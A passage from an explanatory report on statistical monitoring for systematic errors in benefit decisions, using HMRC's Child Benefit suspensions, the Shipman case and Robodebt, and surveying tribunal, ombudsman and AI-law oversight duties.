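Laney's correction still assumes that scatter shrinks as the number of enquiries grows, but a postal delay could move the call rate as much with 10,000 enquiries as with 1,000. A more cautious chart ignores the number of enquiries and uses only the week-to-week changes in the percentage. It puts the upper limit at 13.4%, just above the rate for the week of 29 September. The rate did not exceed that limit until the week of 27 October, when it reached 16.0% and HMRC already knew about the problem. Anhøj and colleagues would object that this chart is meant for groups of equal size, and they are right that it wastes information. The true limit is probably between this one and Laney's.

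### Complaints that did not rise

While calls were climbing, HMRC noted that overall complaints about Child Benefit had not increased. This was poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because the 23,794 claimants were only 0.34% of the families who receive the benefit. Even if each of them had become 20 times as likely to complain as other claimants, total complaints would have risen by less than 7%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

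People whose payments had stopped were also more likely to ring HMRC than to complain formally, because they needed to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC later cited the low number of complaints, and the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people, as evidence about claimants' experience. By February 2026, it had handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants whose payments had stopped.

It is usually best to calculate the rate over the smallest group that the new procedure affects. The model agency's flaw raises the overall refusal rate by only one percentage point, but it raises the rate among the people it affects from 0 to 100 percent.

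### Adding up small changes

A control chart tests each week separately, so its result doesn't reflect that 13.0%, 11.9% and 12.8% occurred in consecutive weeks. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across weeks.

The simplest version keeps a running total that starts at zero and never drops below it. Each week the agency works out how many standard deviations the rate is above its normal average, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to the total. On average, an ordinary week lowers the total by 0.5, and a lasting rise of one standard deviation raises it by 0.5 a week. The agency investigates when the total reaches a threshold, often 4 or 5.

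The cautious chart of HMRC's calls has an average of 7.1% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With those figures, the CUSUM total is zero after the week of 22 September, then 2.3, 4.1 and 6.3 after the next three weeks. With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM would have raised an alarm on 13 October, a few days before HMRC noticed, and with a threshold of 5, a week later. The cautious control chart would not have raised one until November. So on the least favourable reading of the data, a CUSUM would have detected the problem about as early as the staff who answered the phones.

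The same idea works for single cases. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for a version that allows for how ill each patient was. If p is a patient's expected chance of dying and R is the increase in the odds of death that the hospital wants to detect, the total changes by:

**log[R/(1 − p + Rp)] after a death, and log[1/(1 − p + Rp)] after a survival**

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds, so R is 2. The death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67 to the total, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds 0.29. If the patient survives, the total falls by 0.02 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. Going back to zero matters here too, because otherwise a surgeon with years of good results would build up credit, and a sudden decline might take months to show.

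A *sequential probability ratio test* uses the same scores but has two boundaries. The tester concludes that the rate has risen if the total reaches the upper boundary, and that it has not if the total reaches the lower one. Setting the boundaries at plus and minus 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, keeps each kind of mistake to about 1%. This test suits a question with a final answer, such as whether a new program is worse than the old one. A CUSUM is more useful to an agency that expects to keep making decisions for years. Unlike both, the betting test for complaints limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM will eventually raise one, and the agency can only choose how often that happens.

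### Harold Shipman

The best-known test of these methods concerns Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP) who murdered his patients for more than 20 years. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry had identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. Most were older women, and each death looked natural on its own.

A yearly check might miss such a doctor. Suppose 40 of a GP's patients would normally die each year, with a standard deviation of about 6. Ten extra deaths in one year are within ordinary variation. If there are ten extra deaths every year, then after four years there are 40 more than the 160 expected. The standard deviation for four years is only about 13, so the total is more than three standard deviations above the expected number.

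In 2003 Spiegelhalter and three other researchers applied sequential methods to Shipman's record. Their analysis suggested that monitoring could have flagged him at the end of 1985, nearly 13 years before his arrest. He killed the 65th person on the inquiry's list in January 1986, so about 195 of the 260 deaths came after an alarm was possible.

It was possible only in theory, because nobody had collected death rates for individual GPs. When researchers at Imperial College London later tried to assemble them, they could go back no further than 1993. The rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjusting for patients' ages. The researchers widened the alarm limits to allow for this variation and ran a CUSUM for each of 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained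 their figures.

So 11 of the 12 alarms were false, in that nothing sinister lay behind them. At the same rate, a scheme for all 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have flagged almost 300 innocent doctors over seven years. Spiegelhalter and Best still thought monitoring was feasible with good data. They recommended using it for screening, followed by a cautious, staged investigation that looks for innocent explanations first.

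English hospitals now have a system of this kind. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a group at Imperial has run CUSUMs on deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007 and sends monthly alerts to hospitals. The researchers assess each alert before they send it. One early alert helped start the investigation into Stafford Hospital that exposed severe failings in emergency care.

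### Speed against false alarms

An agency can make any of these methods faster by lowering the threshold, but it will then investigate more false alarms. Suppose the model agency normally refuses 26% of claims. It makes about 1,923 decisions a week, so the weekly refusal rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A software update then introduces the flaw, which wrongly refuses about 19 people a week and raises the refusal rate to 27%. The figures below are averages.

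| Method | Weeks until the alarm | People wrongly refused by then | One false alarm every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three standard deviations | 44 | 850 | 14 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 6 | 120 | 2 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 8 | 160 | 6 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 10 | 200 | 18 years |

With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM detects the rise sooner than the control chart and is less prone to false alarms. It has this advantage because the rise is small and lasting. If the refusal rate jumped by three points, both methods would take two or three weeks to detect it. Anhøj and colleagues acknowledge that Shewhart control charts are relatively insensitive to small or gradual shifts.

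The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. At the prices used earlier, an expert examination costs $100,000 and a wrong refusal costs the applicant $1,000. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 catches the flaw two weeks sooner, which saves applicants about $38,000. It also adds one false alarm every ten years, which costs about $10,000 a year in expert examinations. The lower threshold is worthwhile if the agency expects a new flaw of this size more often than about once every four years. For GPs, a false alarm does far more harm because it puts an innocent doctor under suspicion.

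These delays assume that refusals vary only by chance, and HMRC's calls show how optimistic that assumption can be. If refusals varied twice as much as chance alone would produce, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would take about 38 weeks to signal. As with the tests on complaints, running more charts also produces more false alarms. At that threshold, 100 charts would raise five or six a year.

Whoever sets up the chart also has to decide in advance how big a change to look for. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong choice can lead to false alarms, and they developed a chart for medical outcomes that does not require choosing a size in advance.

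### Flaws present from the first day

These charts compare recent decisions with earlier ones, so they show no change if the earlier ones contain the same flaw. If the model agency's software had refused the affected group from its first day, the refusal rate would have been 27% all along, and the agency would have drawn the chart's limits around that rate.

HMRC's call rate has this weakness because the employment check was missing from the start of the rollout in August, so the 6.45% baseline already included calls from people whose payments had been wrongly suspended. The jump in late September must have had another cause, perhaps the faster pace of work or people ringing back because nobody had dealt with their first call. If the jump had set off an alarm, HMRC would have checked the right files partly by luck.

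A comparison with something outside the system can reveal a flaw of this kind. A chart that compared Shipman only with his own past would have treated his early murders as normal, but the Imperial study compared him with other doctors. HMRC could have used its pilot for comparison. The PAYE check removed 12% of matches in the pilot, so HMRC could have predicted that dropping the check for 23,794 cases would lead it to suspend payments to about 2,900 people with evidence of a UK job. The restored check eventually cleared 5,327, partly because it was looser and perhaps partly because the search period was longer.

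In the pilot, 46% of the matches HMRC investigated concerned people who were either cleared by the check or confirmed as eligible after a suspension. The same share of 23,794 is about 11,000 people, compared with the 14,156 that the National Audit Office counted. Before the rollout, HMRC concluded correctly that the eligible claimants affected would be less than 1% of everyone who receives Child Benefit, but about 11,000 eligible people would still have their payments stopped.

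The pilot was less useful for Northern Ireland. Dunton reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs it had probably included only 140 cases from there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. A sample of 140 is large enough to show a big difference, because chance would rarely shift the share of eligible people by more than about eight percentage points. But HMRC would have had to analyse those cases separately, and the employment check may have removed some of them before anyone asked why they had matched.

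A small random audit could also have exposed the flaw early. By 14 September HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries and had another 22,000 to open. An experienced officer running the pilot's employment check on 100 randomly chosen enquiries would probably have found between 12 and 22 people who still seemed to be working in the UK.

When HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026, it opened only 50 a week. It put the PAYE check back at the beginning, excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and gave people at least a month to reply before it stopped any payments. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff followed up with claimants by phone and text. HMRC later told the Treasury Committee that it had completed this phase and moved the work into a controlled routine.

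## Who has a duty to look across cases

After Robodebt, Australia stopped relying on agencies to notice when they repeatedly lost appeals on the same issue. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 replaced the old appeals tribunal with a new one, whose leaders must look for patterns across appeals as well as decide them.

### Australia's new tribunal

The new Administrative Review Tribunal opened on 14 October 2024. Its President must inform ministers, agencies and an advisory body, the Administrative Review Council, of any "systemic issues" that the tribunal identifies in its cases. The old tribunal had no formal way of doing this, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

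The Act does not define a systemic issue. In *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues*, the tribunal's first President, Kyrou (2026), says he looks for a problem that is common to multiple decisions, harms the people concerned, and comes from an agency repeatedly applying the same policy, practice or reading of the law. His description is close to that of a systematic error, but it excludes errors in the applicant's favour.

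The tribunal completes more than 65,000 cases a year, too many for one person to read. The Act therefore requires the heads of the tribunal's eight subject areas to report systemic issues to the President, and Kyrou has extended the task to all members and staff. Before he issues a notice, he invites the head of the agency to comment. After he issues it, the agency or its minister must tell the council within three months what they have done or plan to do, but the notice does not oblige them to change anything.

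Four other parts of the Act address weaknesses that Robodebt exposed:

- The tribunal must publish decisions that the President considers significant for the law, policy or administration.
- It can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The President can send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, at least one of them very senior. Other members must take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases, although they don't have to follow them.
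- The Administrative Review Council, which had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, is active again. It can investigate systemic issues without waiting for a notice, and the government must put its reports before Parliament.

In his 2024 speech on the bill, Kyrou said he would like to think that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt no later than March 2017, when Carney first ruled against averaging. A senior member would probably have told the President about the ruling. The President could then have sent the next averaging case to the panel, where the department would have had to attend, and published the result. Kyrou conceded that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling that case on generous terms. But the President could have alerted ministers and the council at the same time, which a settlement would not have prevented.

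Carney welcomes the reforms but doubts they are enough. He estimates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, so a body that learns about errors from appeals sees very few of them. Agencies may miss the three-month deadline, or meet it without fixing the problem. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so it could still hide how a scheme works.

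### What the reforms have done so far

By July 2026 Kyrou had issued two notices. The first, in December 2024, was on whether agencies should follow tribunal rulings that they are appealing. It followed the August 2024 ruling against the Department of Social Services on income apportionment. The department had appealed and paused affected cases, but if someone wanted a decision anyway, it used its own interpretation of the law.

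Carney thinks the tribunal passed this test "with flying colours". But it was an easy test, because Kyrou had sat on the panel that made the ruling and nobody had to tell him about it.

The Administrative Review Council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. The minutes in *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025) show that it chose to write general guidance instead, and it published that guidance in June 2026. According to the council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026), an agency that disagrees with a ruling can appeal, ask for a stay, or pause similar cases while it does so. Otherwise it should apply the ruling to everyone. The council's chair, Margaret Allars, said that an agency cannot lawfully ignore the decision.

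The guidance appeared almost 22 months after the ruling. If the council had taken as long after Carney's ruling in March 2017, it would have published guidance around New Year 2019, about 11 months before the Federal Court declared that averaging could not establish a debt. A President's notice issued as quickly as the first would have been on the tribunal's website by the end of June 2017, before most of the Robodebt reviews.

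In the apportionment case, the High Court upheld the department's interpretation in 2026, so the tribunal had been wrong. If the department had recalculated every debt as the tribunal directed, it would have repeated one panel's mistake across the whole caseload. Pausing cases avoids that danger, which is a good argument for the council's advice. People who owe money may be happy to wait, but a pause is harder on anyone waiting for a payment.

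The second notice was a better test, because a member of the tribunal's registry staff spotted the problem. The tax office automatically took people's tax refunds to cover supposed debts from overpaid family benefits, without considering whether they needed the money for basic expenses or had already agreed a repayment plan. Both agencies maintained that taking a refund was not a "decision" the tribunal could review. An individual appeal might therefore have failed at the first step, but the President could still report the pattern.

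The Administrative Review Council opened an inquiry in November 2025. Its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) records that the council was still working on its recommendations, while a bill then before Parliament dealt with parts of the problem.

The tribunal missed at least one serious flaw, in an automated system that from April 2022 cancelled unemployment payments in ways that did not match the law. Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected the problem nor referred it to anyone. The department eventually suspended the cancellations itself. The new tribunal is only partly to blame, because the old one, which had no duty to report patterns, heard appeals for the first two and a half years of that period.

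The other powers have rarely been used. By the end of June 2025 the President had referred 18 cases to the Guidance and Appeals Panel, which had made one substantive decision, in a case about online safety. Carney counts 104 published social security decisions by the end of July 2025, compared with 4,358 that the tribunal had completed by the end of June. The Act requires only significant decisions to be published, so a share of about 2% may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished decisions contain another systematic error like Robodebt.

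### Courts and group claims

Courts can bind an agency, but they depend on somebody to bring a case. In 2018 the law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus argued that, besides correcting errors and setting precedents, American judges who hear many appeals from the same agency can notice recurring problems and press the agency to fix them. They called this *problem-oriented oversight*. They had studied social security disability cases, and proposed simple ways for courts to analyse their own data on appeals.

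In a 2005 immigration case, *Benslimane v. Gonzales*, for example, Judge Richard Posner wrote that in the previous year his court had reversed the immigration appeals board, in whole or in part, in 40% of the 136 cases it decided on the merits, compared with 18% of other civil cases that the government was defending. Other courts had made similar criticisms, and early in 2006 the Attorney General ordered a review of the immigration courts. Like any reversal rate, the 40% depended on who had appealed. The comparison with other government cases made it more informative, although those litigants had also chosen to be in court.

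Judges have no general duty to make such comparisons, and an agency that loses a case may decline to apply the ruling to other cases. American lawyers call this *nonacquiescence*. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence* distinguishes two forms. An agency may reject one regional appeals court's ruling in cases that a different court will review, or it may reject a ruling of the court that will review its decisions. The first practice can be defended as a way to let several courts consider a difficult question. The second has attracted the most criticism because people must sue to get the benefit of the court's ruling.

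A group claim makes it harder for an agency to limit a defeat in this way, because the result covers everyone in the group, as it did in the Robodebt class action. The main weakness of that case was that it was slow. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the government agreed to refund the debts.

Such claims also need lawyers, money and someone willing to represent the group. Carney points out that nothing in Australian law prevents a future government from barring legal aid commissions from public interest cases, as an earlier one did. Some tribunals use a cheaper method, deciding one lead case and applying the answer to similar pending appeals. This saves time, but it doesn't help people who never appealed.

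### Ombudsmen and auditors

Some bodies can look for patterns before anyone complains. In January 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating how four Australian agencies, which together accounted for about 96% of applications to the tribunal, learned from tribunal cases. Most had no agency-wide system for using the results to improve their decisions, and some left the cases to fairly junior lawyers.

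The agencies were especially poor at learning from cases they had settled. This matters because an agency that settles every case it expects to lose will have few defeats on record, however bad its decisions are. The Ombudsman recommended that senior managers receive a quarterly report on trends in tribunal cases, including settlements and the share of decisions overturned.

Ombudsmen's powers vary, and the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman cannot open an investigation without a complaint. It could have investigated the 29 suspended Universal Credit claims in Edmonton only if at least one person had complained. The National Audit Office did not need a complaint to examine HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, and the inspector general at the US Department of Veterans Affairs can select files from people who are satisfied with their benefits.

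These bodies usually see far more than a court, because they can ask for an agency's records and draw their own samples. But they choose what to investigate and generally can't order an agency to change a decision. In 2025 Australia gave its Ombudsman more access to records and required officials to assist him. Carney doubts this will be enough, because during Robodebt the Ombudsman did not fully use the powers he already had.

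### Monitoring duties in AI law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a system, usually the company that developed it, and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

| Article | Who must do what | Single cases or patterns? |
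|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that a person can understand it, watch for faults and override its results | Mainly single cases |
| 26 | The deployer assigns trained people to oversee the system, monitors how it works, and suspends it and warns others if it appears dangerous | Both |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use | Patterns |
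| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Single incidents, which authorities can compare |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring aggregate monitoring. But the provider may not know which decisions were wrong, because the agency holds the appeals and complaints. To find errors in the software's recorded decisions, the provider needs reference decisions to compare them with, and the Act doesn't prescribe random audits to produce these. A careful provider would write such audits into its contract with the agency.

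Article 73 may also miss errors that do modest harm to many people. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It is unclear whether underpaying a benefit by 5% would qualify, even if the same flaw affects 100,000 people.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

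A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 (M-25-21) already sets duties for American federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards for poor performance and harm, train the people who oversee it, and give those affected a way to appeal. The testing and monitoring cover patterns across cases, which individual appeals don't. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, so it would not have covered the Arkansas home-care algorithm.

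A larger gap in both sets of rules is that the EU Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the American memorandum has a similar exclusion. Both would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging, Gothenburg's straight-line distances and Colorado's nine hundred incorrect rules. Simple programs can produce systematic errors just as complex ones can, so a duty to look across cases should depend on how many people a system affects and how badly, not on how complex it is.

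Australia's Royal Commission recommended rules for automated decisions in general, including those made by simple programs. According to Carney, the government consulted on the idea in late 2024 and did not return to it until July 2026. From December 2026, a change to Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose that they use programs to make significant decisions, but not to explain how the programs work.

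### What happens to the individual

Looking across cases risks leaving an agency satisfied with a good average. If the model agency repaired its flaw, its error rate would fall to about 3%, and it could reasonably tell the public that its software worked well. But about 3,000 people a year would still get a wrong decision, each for a different reason. An audit can estimate the number of these errors, but somebody has to open each person's file to correct the decision.

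Appeals currently reach only 150 of those 3,000 people, which is a poor record. But no change to the software would help the 150, and each of them is legally entitled to a correct decision, however accurate the agency is on average. Appeals also supply evidence about shared errors. The 50 from the affected group would lead the agency to the flaw. An agency that paid for monitoring by restricting appeals would remove the only remedy for scattered errors and also weaken its monitoring.

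Learning more from the appeals the agency already hears would take much less work. Reviewers would need about 33 hours a year to record the cause of each of its 200 reversals, at ten minutes each. Hearings can also provide information that files don't, as happened when the department left Carney's questions unanswered.

The objection is stronger when an agency has to choose between one person's case and the system as a whole. A lawyer might advise a client to accept a settlement even if a ruling would help thousands of others, and the client is entitled to accept. That is a good reason to give the duty to look for patterns to the agency, the tribunal and the auditor rather than to people trying to get their own money back.

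### Reopening decisions for people who never appealed

Most of the duties described so far concern future decisions. Allars said that agencies should apply a tribunal's interpretation to "future cases", which doesn't help someone the agency refused last year. In the model agency, 950 people in the affected group would still have the wrong decision after every justified appeal had succeeded and a programmer had fixed the software.

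Agencies have reasons to leave old decisions alone. People and governments need to treat a decision as final at some point, and old records may be missing. Reopening everything could also mean demanding money back from people who were overpaid through no fault of their own. But appeal deadlines are based on the assumption that people could have known something was wrong, and in Arkansas even the officials had not known about the cerebral palsy error.

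The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986). The Social Security Administration had used an unpublished policy to deny disability benefits to people with mental illnesses, and many of them had missed the 60-day deadline for going to court. The Court let them join a class action anyway because they could not have known about the policy, and it upheld an order to reopen their cases.

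British law is less generous. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a higher tribunal or court finds that the government has misread benefit law, other claimants generally gain only from the date of the ruling. Lawyers call this the anti-test-case rule. It limits the cost of a defeat, but the longer an agency avoids a ruling, the less it may have to pay.

The Department for Work and Pensions at first applied this kind of limit to a mistake of its own. From 2011 it moved people from older sickness benefits to Employment and Support Allowance, and for many of them staff checked only whether they had paid enough National Insurance contributions, not whether a low income entitled them to more money. In 2018 the National Audit Office reported an estimate that about 70,000 people had lost £5,000 each on average. The department planned to repay only what they had lost since October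 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling. After the Child Poverty Action Group began legal action, the department accepted that the law required it to repay them from the date of the original mistake.

The department then went through about 600,000 cases and by June 2021 had made about 118,000 payments, worth more than £600 million. It did much of this by asking people about their circumstances, because its records did not show who had been entitled to the extra money. The model agency would have the same difficulty, since its records show who is self-employed but may not show who has childcare costs. It could write to every self-employed person it had refused and ask about childcare costs. If it instead invited them to appeal, and they did so at the same rate as before, about 48 of the remaining 950 would appeal.
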